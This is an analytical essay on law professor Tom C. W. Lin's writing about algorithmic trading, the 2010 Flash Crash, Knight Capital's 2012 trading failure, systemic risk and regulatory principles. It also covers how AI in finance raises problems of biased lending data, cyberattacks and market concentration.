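# Tom C. W. Lin on AI in finance and systemic risk

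## Computer-run markets, the Flash Crash and Lin's starting point, up to 2013

Tom C. W. Lin is a law professor at Temple University in Philadelphia and holds the Murray H. Shusterman Chair there. Temple Law School's profile page, *Tom C.W. Lin*, lists Lin's fields as corporate governance, business organizations, securities law and financial technology. Since 2013 Lin has argued that computers and artificial intelligence have changed financial markets faster than the law has changed, that this creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that it is often unclear who should be held responsible for the harm.

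Systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads until the whole financial system stops working. A bank that cannot pay its debts leaves its lenders short of money, and they may then be unable to pay theirs. After the 2008 crisis, much of the debate about this danger concerned size. A firm is "too big to fail" when it is so large that a government feels bound to rescue it. Lin shares the worry about size but thinks that speed and connections can also spread a failure.

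Two US agencies regulate these markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities, mainly shares and bonds, along with the exchanges, brokers and funds that deal in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees derivatives such as futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now.

In algorithmic trading, a computer program chooses and places orders. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, testified in May 2010 that large investors such as pension funds use algorithmic trading widely, often to split one big trade into many small ones and get a better average price. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that places large numbers of orders within seconds or fractions of a second. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far.

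### How trading moved onto computers

In *The New Investor*, a 2013 article in the UCLA Law Review, Lin traces the shift to computer-run markets to new technology and SEC reforms. In the 1990s, electronic communication networks began to match buyers with sellers by computer, so a firm could trade without a salesperson or dealer in between. The SEC provided for such venues in Regulation ATS, its rules for "alternative trading systems". In April 2001, US share prices switched from fractions of a dollar to decimals. This cut the smallest price step to a cent, which suited programs written to profit from tiny price differences. In 2005, Regulation NMS linked the separate venues into one national market. Under its rules, a venue generally may not fill an order at a worse price than another venue is showing.

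The SEC got the competition it wanted, along with a market in which distance from the exchange's computer matters. Every 100 miles adds about a millisecond to a trade, so firms that can afford it rent space next door. Financial firms also use computers for more than trading. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, uses a system called Aladdin to measure risk and help clients decide where to invest. In 2008 BlackRock used it to help the US Treasury with the rescues of Bear Stearns, AIG and Citigroup, among others.

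Lin put high-frequency trading at about 60% of the seven billion shares that changed hands each day in the United States in 2011. Estimates from those years vary widely. A WatersTechnology columnist, in *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, came across figures of 51% and 70% on consecutive days. For 2025, the trade publication Markets Media gives close to 45% for a broader group that includes all market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell) other than banks. The exchange operator Cboe reported a total of 17.6 billion shares a day in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*, and 45% of that is nearly eight billion, compared with roughly four billion in Lin's figure. The fast firms' share has probably fallen since 2011, while the amount they trade has roughly doubled.

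Lin also expected trading to keep moving from public exchanges to dark pools, private venues that hide orders from other traders, and wrote that most share trading already took place in less regulated private markets. That looks like an overstatement. The closest figure in the article is that other computerised exchanges, several of them also public, handled more than 60% of the 2010 trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The trading firm Virtu (2026) put off-exchange trading at about 47% of US share volume early in 2026, which includes both dark pools and trades where brokers and dealers fill small investors' orders themselves.

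### May 6, 2010

Lin starts from the Flash Crash, when US share prices fell and partly recovered within minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC spent months reconstructing it, and MarketWatch published their summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Traders were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was already down about 2.5%. The E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, was central to the crash. Orders waiting to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

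At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Overland Park, Kansas, as CNNMoney noted in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The firm said that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale of this kind partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

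High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, and from 2:41 p.m. they sold aggressively to reduce their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and under the 9% rule higher volume made the sell program sell faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. Much of this volume came from the same contracts being resold, so it was a poorer sign of willing buyers than heavy volume normally is. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The E-Mini lost about 3% in four minutes and then a further 1.7% in 15 seconds, by which time the orders waiting to buy had fallen to $58 million.

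Other traders had meanwhile spread the fall from futures, which the CFTC regulates, to shares, which the SEC regulates. They bought the E-Mini, which was now cheaper than the shares in its index, and sold those shares, or a fund that tracks the index, to profit from the gap.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini futures contract trades, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and after trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb. The sell program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest into a rising market until about 2:51 p.m. So the order, though large, pushed prices down only when there were almost no buyers.

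Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices lurched, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there was terrible news they had not yet heard. Some firms offered to trade less, and many left the market altogether. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", prices very far from the market that dealers post only to meet their duty to quote. Accenture fell from $40 to one cent, while Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. At its lowest, the Dow was 9.16% below the previous day's close, and about $1 trillion of market value had gone. By 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the main indices closed about 3% down. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. changed hands within 10% of the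 2:40 price.

### What caused it

The Flash Crash had "no one culprit", Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner on the day the regulators reported. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold over 80,000 E-Mini contracts net, and the famous sell order made up less than half of that. High-frequency traders deepened the fall by competing with those investors to sell, but they did not start it.

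Lin's article is not quite consistent about what caused the Flash Crash. On the opening page, Lin blames "automated computer programs". Later, Lin writes that the regulators did not put the whole blame on such trading, but said it drained the market of buyers and made the swings worse. The second version is better. Lin also writes that other programs began to sell seconds *after* the $4.1 billion sale was complete, but in the regulators' timeline they were selling from 2:41 p.m., ten minutes before it finished. The correction rather helps Lin's argument, because several programs running at once, each reacting to the volume that the others create, is much closer to what worried Lin than one sale setting off a chain of others, which is an old kind of panic.

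Another possible cause emerged only in 2015, after Lin wrote. US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, with fraud and with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016), Sarao placed large orders on one side of the E-Mini market to give a false impression of interest. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) tied the charges directly to the crash. When he was sentenced to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), wrote only that the bogus trades "may have contributed". That seems about right, because false orders could have helped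 scare buyers away but do not replace the other explanations for the crash.

Because none of the market-wide circuit breakers had gone off on May 6, the SEC approved new ones for single shares. These at first covered shares in the S&P 500, and paused trading for five minutes if a price had moved 10% in the previous five. But that September, by Lin's account, a faulty algorithm sent Progress Energy from $44.57 to $4.57 in minutes, and the shares kept falling on Nasdaq after the breakers had triggered. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two agencies thought the five-second halt in futures had worked well but might be too short if big news set off the next fall.

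### The investor as cyborg

Lin uses the term "cyborg finance" for an industry in which people and machines make decisions together. The term found some use among regulators. Temple Law School reports that J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, discussed Lin's research on it in a lecture at Harvard. In *The New Investor*, Lin argues that cyborg finance creates a legal problem because US securities law is based on a hypothetical human investor.

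Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits misleading investors about a fact only if the fact is material, meaning important enough to matter to a "reasonable investor". The Supreme Court defined the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably have considered it important when voting. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the test to fraud under Rule 10b-5. Courts have never agreed on who the reasonable investor is, but Lin argues that in practice the law has been based on the rational actor of economic theory, who takes in all the information, weighs it coolly and holds shares for the long term. If investors are like that, the natural way to protect them is to make companies disclose more.

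Psychologists and behavioural economists have shown at length that real investors are not like that. In 1999, for example, shares in a company called Computer Literacy rose 33% in a day after it renamed itself fatbrain.com. Lin calls this second type the irrational investor. The third type, the "new investor", is a person with a computer who is better informed, faster and less emotional than earlier investors, can spread money over more kinds of asset, and is more modest about what anyone can predict. Lin presents this type as both a description and an aspiration.

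To show how much faster trading has become, Lin quotes figures for the average holding period of a share, which fell from four years at the end of the Second World War to eight months in 2000, two months in 2008 and 22 seconds in 2011. The last figure cannot be an average for all shares and at most describes the fastest traders. A trading day lasts 23,400 seconds, so with an average holding period of 22 seconds, every share in the country would change hands about a thousand times a day. Since seven billion shares were traded daily, that would mean fewer than seven million shares existed.

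Still, the mismatch with the law is real, and the Flash Crash illustrates it better than Lin's own portrait does. Disclosure protects people who read it and think. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts responded only to trading volume, so no company disclosure would have changed what it did. The law's preference for long-term investors is also a problem. When the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, it declared that its duty is to long-term investors where their interests conflict with those of short-term traders, and Lin asks whether the law should now protect short-term investors too. Intent is a further difficulty, because financial crimes generally require a guilty state of mind and a machine has none. Lin raises these as questions and leaves the answers to later work.

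An obvious reply is that a reasonable person cares about the same facts with or without a computer, such as profits, debts and lawsuits, so a court could keep the old test and simply imagine a faster reader. But Lin's category is very wide, covering both a saver who checks a portfolio with a broker's online tool and a firm that trades in milliseconds. By an estimate that Lin cites, only about 400 of some 20,000 US trading firms were behind the high-frequency trades of 2010. The reply works well for the saver but is much weaker for the 400 firms, because their programs may not be reading company news at all.

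Lin would keep machines in finance, but with people still choosing the data, writing the programs and judging the results. Lin draws this conclusion from the models that banks relied on before 2008, which had not allowed for a long, steep fall in US house prices. In Lin's comparison, machines have the strengths and weaknesses of legal rules, while people have those of legal standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is precise but can give a foolish result in a case nobody foresaw. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", can be adapted to each case but leaves people unsure what it requires.

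Lin was less hopeful about regulators. Their powers stop at national borders, which money crosses freely, and they have far less to spend than the firms they watch. New rules also tend to come after a disaster, as the Securities Acts did after the crash of 1929 and the Dodd-Frank Act did after 2008. Lin warned that the speed and connections of cyborg finance had created two systemic risks, which he called "too fast to save" and "too linked to fail".

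## Two systemic risks and ten principles for regulators, 2014

Lin set out the two risks in *The New Financial Industry*, a 2014 article in the Alabama Law Review, and sent it to the SEC that April with a letter, *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable* (2014). In Lin's summary, they will be "at least as challenging and pressing" as "too big to fail".

### Too linked to fail

"Too linked to fail" is Lin's term for the risk that a firm or product of any size spreads harm through its connections. Some firms are connected by contracts: JPMorgan Chase lends to, trades with and holds assets for so many other firms that its troubles would quickly spread to them. Financial products also connect firms. A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays investors from the instalments on many home loans. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools such bonds and sells claims on the income in slices,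 some safer than others. Before 2008 these products tied thousands of mortgages and hundreds of CDOs to many institutions, so a bank could lose money on home loans it had not made.

Firms that don't deal with each other can also fail together if they follow similar strategies. When one has to sell, the price falls, the others' holdings lose value, and some of them have to sell too.

Lin's main example of a small but dangerous firm is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund) with fewer than 200 employees. In 1998 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, organised an industry-funded $3.6 billion rescue because the fund's failure would have caused many investment banks heavy losses and spread panic. The case supports Lin's point about connections more than the point about size, since a fund that needs $3.6 billion is small only by head count. Lin's later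 examples, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the government debts of Greece, Italy and Spain, were all large. AI did not cause any of these crises. The risk looks more like an old one that technology may have made worse than the new one Lin describes.

### Too fast to save

"Too fast to save" is the risk that losses will happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. Lin relies here on Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, who compared the 1987 crash with the 2010 Flash Crash in a July 2011 speech. The Bank for International Settlements republished the speech. Computer programs made the selling worse in both crashes. Haldane thought regulators could feasibly have prevented the 1987 crash, but in 2010 the chance to act might have passed before they noticed it.

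The speech also gives a better example than any of Lin's. In 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee switched on an algorithm by mistake, and the firm took 47 minutes to realise it.

By comparison, Lin's case of Société Générale is a poor fit. A trader nearly destroyed the French bank with $69 billion of unauthorised positions, but by Lin's own account he built them up over several months, so the bank had plenty of time to notice. Lin also repeats the impossible 22-second holding period from *The New Investor*, and cites Scott Patterson's book *Dark Pools* for it.

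### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Lin mentions Knight Capital only in passing, but it is probably the best test of the idea. Knight was a broker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on August 1, 2012.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for its order router. The router splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends those to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power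 Peg again. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without the counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

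Speed made the mistake very expensive, but people had time to stop it. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the faulty system ran for 45 minutes. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing, but their monitoring program could not block orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no written plan for such an emergency. In the SEC's view, a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the whole thing.

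The SEC held Knight liable and named no employee as a respondent in its order. The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders. In the first case under the rule, Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market, because the firm had a duty to control its program. This avoided the problem of machine intent that Lin had raised in 2013.

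The wider system survived for several reasons. In a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, said that the new circuit breakers had paused some of the stocks and that clear rules had settled which trades the exchanges could cancel. Knight bore most of the loss. Within days, six firms invested $400 million in the company, according to Knight Capital Group (2012). They received about 73% of it, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*, so the old shareholders lost heavily.

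Two of the rescuers also depended on Knight. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reported that in the previous quarter Stifel Nicolaus had sent Knight 38% of its market orders in shares listed on the New York exchange, and TD Ameritrade 9%. These links could have spread the damage, but they also gave other firms a reason to contain it, much as they had at Long-Term Capital Management.

### Do automatic pauses solve the problem?

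They solve part of it. Lin quotes Haldane's speech but leaves out his remark that the automatic five-second pause in the Flash Crash "worked" because it gave human traders time to take stock and to buy (BIS carries the full text). *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a study for the UK government, found that the Flash Crash was slow enough, in principle, for a person with a big enough "stop" button to have halted it. The study was concerned with events that last less than a second.

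In addition to pauses, the SEC later barred trades in a share outside a band around its recent price, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The band is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, and it doubles around the opening and close of trading. The SEC also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide pause to a 7% fall.

But these rules respond to prices, and Knight's problem was the size of its positions. By the SEC's count, only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% with Knight doing most of the trading. Knight could keep trading any stock whose price stayed calm. It needed a switch that cut off its own orders. A five-minute trading pause is even less useful when the losses are real, because it does not help homeowners pay their mortgages.

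Lin offers no measure to show that either risk matches "too big to fail", and the figures in the article suggest that neither does. The US government put $85 billion into the insurer AIG in 2008, about 185 times what Knight lost, and neither Knight nor Long-Term Capital Management took public money. According to a Bank of England speech that the BIS republished, the pound fell nearly 10% against the dollar in October 2016 but recovered quickly, as markets had after the Flash Crash. Connections between firms spread the crisis of 2008, but many of the firms at its centre were also enormous, so the effects of connection and size are hard to separate. Lin may still prove right about the future, because surviving several near misses, as Haldane called the Flash Crash, does not show that the system is safe.

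### Why regulators fall behind

Lin returns here to the three weaknesses of regulators sketched in *The New Investor*. One of these is jurisdiction, since an international investment bank answers to many regulators with overlapping and conflicting rules, while other business has hardly any supervision. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay, traded for years before 2008 with little oversight. Firms can exploit these differences by arranging a deal to fall under the lightest rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage.

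Another is "origination", meaning how rules come about. Financial firms constantly invent products for profit, whereas Congress, for example, passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. By the time a rule is ready, the industry may have moved on to new products.

The last is resources. SEC officials told Congress in 2011 that the agency had lost 10% of its staff because of three years of frozen or reduced budgets, and that its investment in computer systems had fallen by about half. The CFTC's budget rose over five years from $111 million to about $200 million, but the markets it oversees grew more than tenfold. Regulators pay far less than the firms they supervise, so they struggle to keep experts. The firms also lobby, and Lin warns that regulators can become "captured", meaning they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

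### The ten principles

Lin offers ten principles to guide regulators and admits that some of them compete with one another. Under "embrace reality," he says regulators should stop assuming that investors are perfectly rational. They should also stop sorting firms into single categories such as bank or broker, since JPMorgan Chase does the work of several. Lin also warns them against assuming that a system is safe if every firm in it is safe. For instance, if all banks hoard cash to protect themselves, none of them lends.

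The principle "enhance disclosure" would have companies publish more raw data for computers to analyse, as well as documents in plain English. Ordinary investors would gain indirectly, from businesses that repackage the data and from more accurate prices. More disclosure would not have helped with Knight, because the firm did not know about its fault. Data that only machines can read quickly may also favour the fastest traders.

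Under "slow down", Lin suggests releasing sensitive figures, such as unemployment data, from several places at once so that it matters less whose computer is nearest. The same principle covers circuit breakers and kill switches, which cut off a trading system that has gone wrong. Knight is a good argument for kill switches. Haldane considered a minimum time for which every order must stand. He expected that dealers would then charge a wider gap between buying and selling prices in normal times, but more of them might keep trading in a crisis. He thought that regulators had long favoured efficiency and that it might be time to give stability more weight (BIS).

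The principles "mind the gaps" and "coordinate" address the problem of jurisdiction. Every new rule creates a boundary that somebody will try to get around. When regulators tightened the rules on swaps (contracts to exchange payments), some firms converted their swaps into futures, which were treated more favorably. Common standards across agencies and countries would leave fewer such gaps. But Lin also warns that too much coordination may lead regulators and firms to behave like a herd. If every bank measures risk the same way, they may all sell at the same moment, which is one of the ways Lin says linked firms fail.

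"Trust but verify" is the most contested of the ten principles. Under this principle, governments would rely more on private regulation, meaning rules and monitoring that firms or industry bodies apply to themselves and one another. Firms operate across borders, know their own business and can afford good technology, so private regulation seems to address all three of the regulators' weaknesses. Banks that lend to one another also have a reason to monitor each other.

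Yet Lin has just warned that the industry captures its regulators, so it is odd to respond by having the industry do more of the regulating. He cites the legal scholar Saule Omarova both for a study of how banks captured one of their regulators and for the case that firms can supervise themselves across borders. In *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, used Knight to argue that self-regulation had failed. Lin replies that his proposal is not deregulation, because the government would keep its oversight. Firms already have internal rules and compliance departments, and he thinks the question is how to combine these with government oversight.

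The market access rule was such a combination, and Knight's case shows how one can go wrong. The government set the duty, while the firm designed and reviewed its own controls. Knight's reviewers listed the existing controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem and looked no further (SEC). Outsiders checked the controls only after the disaster. Lin's principle needs somebody independent to verify them beforehand, and Lin does not say in the article who would pay for that.

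Under the principle "Incentivize", regulators would use rewards as well as penalties. Before 2008, the financial executives who owned the most stock in their own companies ran Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, all of which many people later judged to have taken excessive risks. Lin therefore discusses paying executives partly in the firm's debt, which loses value if the firm gets into trouble but does not rise much if a gamble succeeds. He also suggests tax credits for better computer security. Rewards may do little to prevent carelessness, since nobody checked Knight's eighth server even though the firm stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

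"Promote self-insurance" means that the industry should cover its own losses, through larger reserves, a fund paid for by transaction fees, or bankruptcy rules better suited to complex firms. Insurance can encourage the risks it covers. Lin accepts that governments will probably never let the whole system collapse, so the aim is to make bailouts smaller.

The remaining two principles concern the form of the rules. "Customize" means favoring narrow rules over broad ones. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 had 37 pages and Dodd-Frank had 848, and Lin thinks a single rule for very different firms wastes money on compliance. But more narrow rules leave more gaps between them, and writing each one takes staff that, by Lin's account, the agencies lack.

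The principle "review, renew, reform, or relinquish" would make new rules expire on a set date unless renewed (a sunset provision), or at least set a date to review them. Lin argues that legislators overestimate a danger just after a disaster and then grow attached to whatever they have passed. The principle applies equally to laws that loosen regulation.

Lin acknowledges opponents of sunsets, including the law professor John Coffee. Coffee argues that legislators can overcome the financial industry's resistance "only after a catastrophic market collapse", which suggests that sunsets are risky. A rule passed after one crash would expire in calm years, when lobbyists are strong and voters are not paying attention. Another critic, Rebecca Kysar, adds that temporary laws disrupt planning. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010 and first enforced it in October 2013, so a three-year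 sunset would have ended the rule a month later unless the agency had acted. Fixed reviews without automatic expiry would keep most of the benefit Lin wants and avoid most of this risk.

### Who took up the ideas

In April 2014, after the SEC held a meeting on cybersecurity, Lin wrote to the agency and pressed four points from the two articles: the two systemic risks, the mixture of human and machine decisions, rewards for firms that improve their security quickly, and more private regulation. That September, The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of Cyborg Finance* summarised the article without criticism.

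CFTC commissioner Giancarlo's lecture at Harvard is the clearest sign of official interest. In the passage that Temple Law School quotes, he credits Lin with the name "cyborg finance" and expects the changing roles of people and machines to have broad effects on markets, the law and society. He does not mention any of the ten principles there.

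## The limits and dangers of AI in finance, 2019

Lin's earlier articles were mostly about trading. *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law* (Lin, 2019), published in the Fordham Law Review, covers "financial artificial intelligence" more broadly, including AI in trading, lending, risk management and other financial work. Lin grants that it has made finance cheaper, faster and open to more people, but he sets out four dangers: code that cannot capture human behaviour, biased data, cyberattacks and systemic risk.

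In June 2021, when US bank regulators asked for comments on how financial firms use AI, Von Struensee (2021) sent them the full text of Lin's article in *Comments of Susan Von Struensee, JD, MPH*. Her covering letter repeats Lin's own summary in Temple 10-Q's *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law* (2020) almost word for word.

### What code leaves out

Any computer model of a market has to simplify. Lin argues that people are too changeable to describe with precise mathematics, so a simplified model looks more accurate than it is and has blind spots that its users do not expect. His main example is again the risk models that financial firms trusted before 2008. He adds that much financial work, such as negotiating a deal or presenting to a board, depends on tone and gesture. He wrote that AI could not fully decipher a phrase as simple as "it's fine", though he acknowledged in a footnote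 that many people can't either.

Lin writes as if programmers put a system's assumptions into its code, which is true of older programs. A machine-learning program, as Allen (2019) explains in *Driverless Finance*, draws its own rules from large data sets, so its blind spots come largely from the data. Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, gives a clearer example than Lin does. A program trained on data from 1995 to 2000 would have ranked internet companies above everything else. It might well have recommended Pets.com, which raised $82 million from investors in 2000 and went bankrupt nine months later. The program would have read its data correctly, but the market changed after the data ended.

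### How biased data produces a biased decision

Lin gives a deliberately crude example of bias in historical data. If a firm used records of professional workers from the 1940s to the 1970s to predict who would succeed in such jobs, the system would probably recommend white men of a certain age. It would do so because employers of that time shut other people out and the records reflect this, not because anyone had written a prejudiced program.

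A lending program can discriminate even if nobody tells it to. Suppose a bank has records of 2,000 old loan applications, half from the north of a city and half from the south, and 80% of the applicants in each half would have repaid. The loan officers distrusted an ethnic group that lived mostly in the south, so they approved 800 northern applications and only 400 southern ones. The bank deletes every mention of ethnicity and builds a program to imitate those decisions. From the records, the program estimates that a northern application has an 80% chance of approval and a southern one 40%. If the bank sets it to approve anything above 50%, and nothing else in the records separates the applicants, it will approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south. This is harsher than the officers' decisions, and it turns away 800 people who would have repaid.

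The bank could train the program on repayment instead of approval. That would help if the southerners who got loans had repaid as often as the northerners. But if the officers had also charged southerners more interest, their loans would have been harder to repay, and the south would look like a worse risk. The bank also does not find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Magnuson adds that one lender's refusals may end up in the data that other lenders use, so that one rejection leads to more.

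Johnson, Pasquale and Chapman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Bias in Finance*, warn that a neutral-looking fact such as an address can stand in for a legally protected trait, even when developers have expressly programmed the system not to discriminate. The data may also be wrong. They cite a 2004 study by US consumer groups in which 79% of credit reports contained errors, and 25% had errors serious enough to cause a refusal.

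Lin also argues that a lender might have good moral reasons to reject an AI system's recommendation, even if the prediction behind it is accurate. For example, a system might recommend higher interest rates for military veterans or some minorities. Lin therefore wants people to check such systems at critical decision points.

### Cyberattacks

Lin warns of "virtual threats" to financial firms that run on data and networks. Attackers have more ways into these firms, and when millions of dollars can move in a fraction of a second, there is little time to catch a theft or a mistake. IBM found in 2019 that finance and insurance was the most attacked industry. Lin says the threats come from foreign states, criminals and hired hackers, but also from disloyal or careless employees. He cites an earlier IBM report that attributed 95% of data breaches to human error.

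In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported an attack on the White House. Trading programs acted on the false report, and the market briefly lost $136 billion in value. The hackers did not need to break into any trading firm, because the programs were designed to treat news reports as accurate.

Attackers can also exploit the way a system interprets its inputs. Magnuson describes an experiment in which a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image-recognition program misread it every time, though any person would still have recognised it. Similarly, a criminal who works out which patterns set off a bank's fraud alarm can avoid them.

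Lin expected states and criminals to use AI as a weapon. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency was describing attacks in general, not only those on banks. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

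### Systemic risk and accidents

Lin repeats the ideas of "too linked to fail" and "too fast to save" from the earlier articles almost unchanged. He thinks AI worsens the first risk because many firms use similar programs, and the second because it makes trading even faster. He adds that a bank might become too important to fail because of the size of its databases as well as its balance sheet. He does not explain how this would happen, but presumably other firms would have come to depend on the data.

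Lin also draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that breakdowns are inevitable, however careful people are. Small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Lin expects "normal financial accidents" to become more frequent as AI spreads. His examples are the failures that stopped trading for hours at Nasdaq in 2013 and at the New York Stock Exchange in 2015. Both were ordinary computer failures, so they support Perrow's point about complexity but don't show that AI makes the problem worse. Knight Capital would have been a better example, since its losses came from several small faults that would have done little harm alone.

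Apart from accidents, the article's main additions since 2014 are biased data and AI's effect on competition. It covers more ground than *The New Financial Industry*, but its proposals are much vaguer.

### What Lin recommends

Lin argues that when a firm saves money on cybersecurity, it keeps the savings, while an attack on it may also harm the firms it deals with. A few well-defended banks are not enough if their suppliers and trading partners have weak defences. He therefore wants governments to reward firms for improving their defences faster and for cooperating with one another and with regulators. He does not say what the rewards should be, although in 2014 he had suggested tax credits.

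On competition, Lin fears that firms with the most data will build the best AI, attract more customers and so collect still more data. Antitrust authorities were then investigating Google, Amazon and Facebook, and he thought large banks might be next. He mentions reports that banks such as JPMorgan Chase had hired more software developers than Google or Microsoft, but the source is a 2014 product brief from a software company. Magnuson shares the worry but argues that an algorithm is much easier to copy than a factory, so AI may eventually help small firms catch up.

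The last area is society. *Implications of Financial Artificial Intelligence*, Lin's summary for an Oxford law blog, says that people who work in finance will have to adapt and that many may not manage to. The journal article is more optimistic and calls AI an ally of the people who use it. In both, Lin asks regulators to keep sight of the social purposes of finance and to protect equal access and transparency. The article lists homes, education and health care among the things people need finance for. Lin accepts that regulatory aims can conflict, since a rule that makes a system more transparent may also make it less efficient, but he does not say which should take priority.

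### Four other answers

Other legal scholars were more specific. The bank in the lending example shows how they differ.

Magnuson, a law professor at Texas A&M University, would rely mostly on existing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age, so regulators would need better ways to audit the bank's program but not a new statute. He worries most that people will trust AI too much. An official who sees a risk score tends to start from that number and adjust it only a little. Following the score is also safer for the official's career, because an official who followed it can blame the program if the loan goes bad, while one who overruled it has to explain why.

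This is a problem for Lin, who wants people at the critical decision points, because a person who nearly always agrees with the machine is a poor safeguard. Lin's own example of the 2008 financial crisis fits Magnuson's account rather well, because the models were flawed but the firms also chose to believe them.

Johnson and colleagues make the strongest proposals on lending. They want regulators to consider a formal rule limiting, and in some cases banning, algorithms in consumer credit. Where lenders may use AI, the system should provide reasons for its decisions. In the example, an explanation would reveal that the program was rejecting people for living in the south. They also want state authorities to keep enforcing their own consumer laws, with joint state and federal standards as a minimum. In 2018 a federal regulator announced that online lenders could apply for a national bank charter,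 which would free them from some state rules, including limits on interest rates. Even accurate predictions would leave some concerns, because a customer who often pays late can be more profitable than a reliable one.

Allen, a law professor at American University, is concerned with the stability of the whole financial system. She would require firms to get approval before they use a new financial algorithm. The firm would run stress tests, consider how the product might affect the wider system and report the results. It would not have to prove the product safe, which she thinks is impossible. Regulators could run the program in a test mode and watch how it responds, so they would not need to read its code. Some automatic contracts would need a built-in circuit breaker. She accepts that these rules would delay or prevent some useful products.

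She favors acting early because the usual emergency measures may not work on machines. Central banks have sometimes calmed a panic by promising support, but nobody knows how trading programs would respond to such a promise. This extends Lin's idea of "too fast to save," since even help that arrives in time might have no effect.

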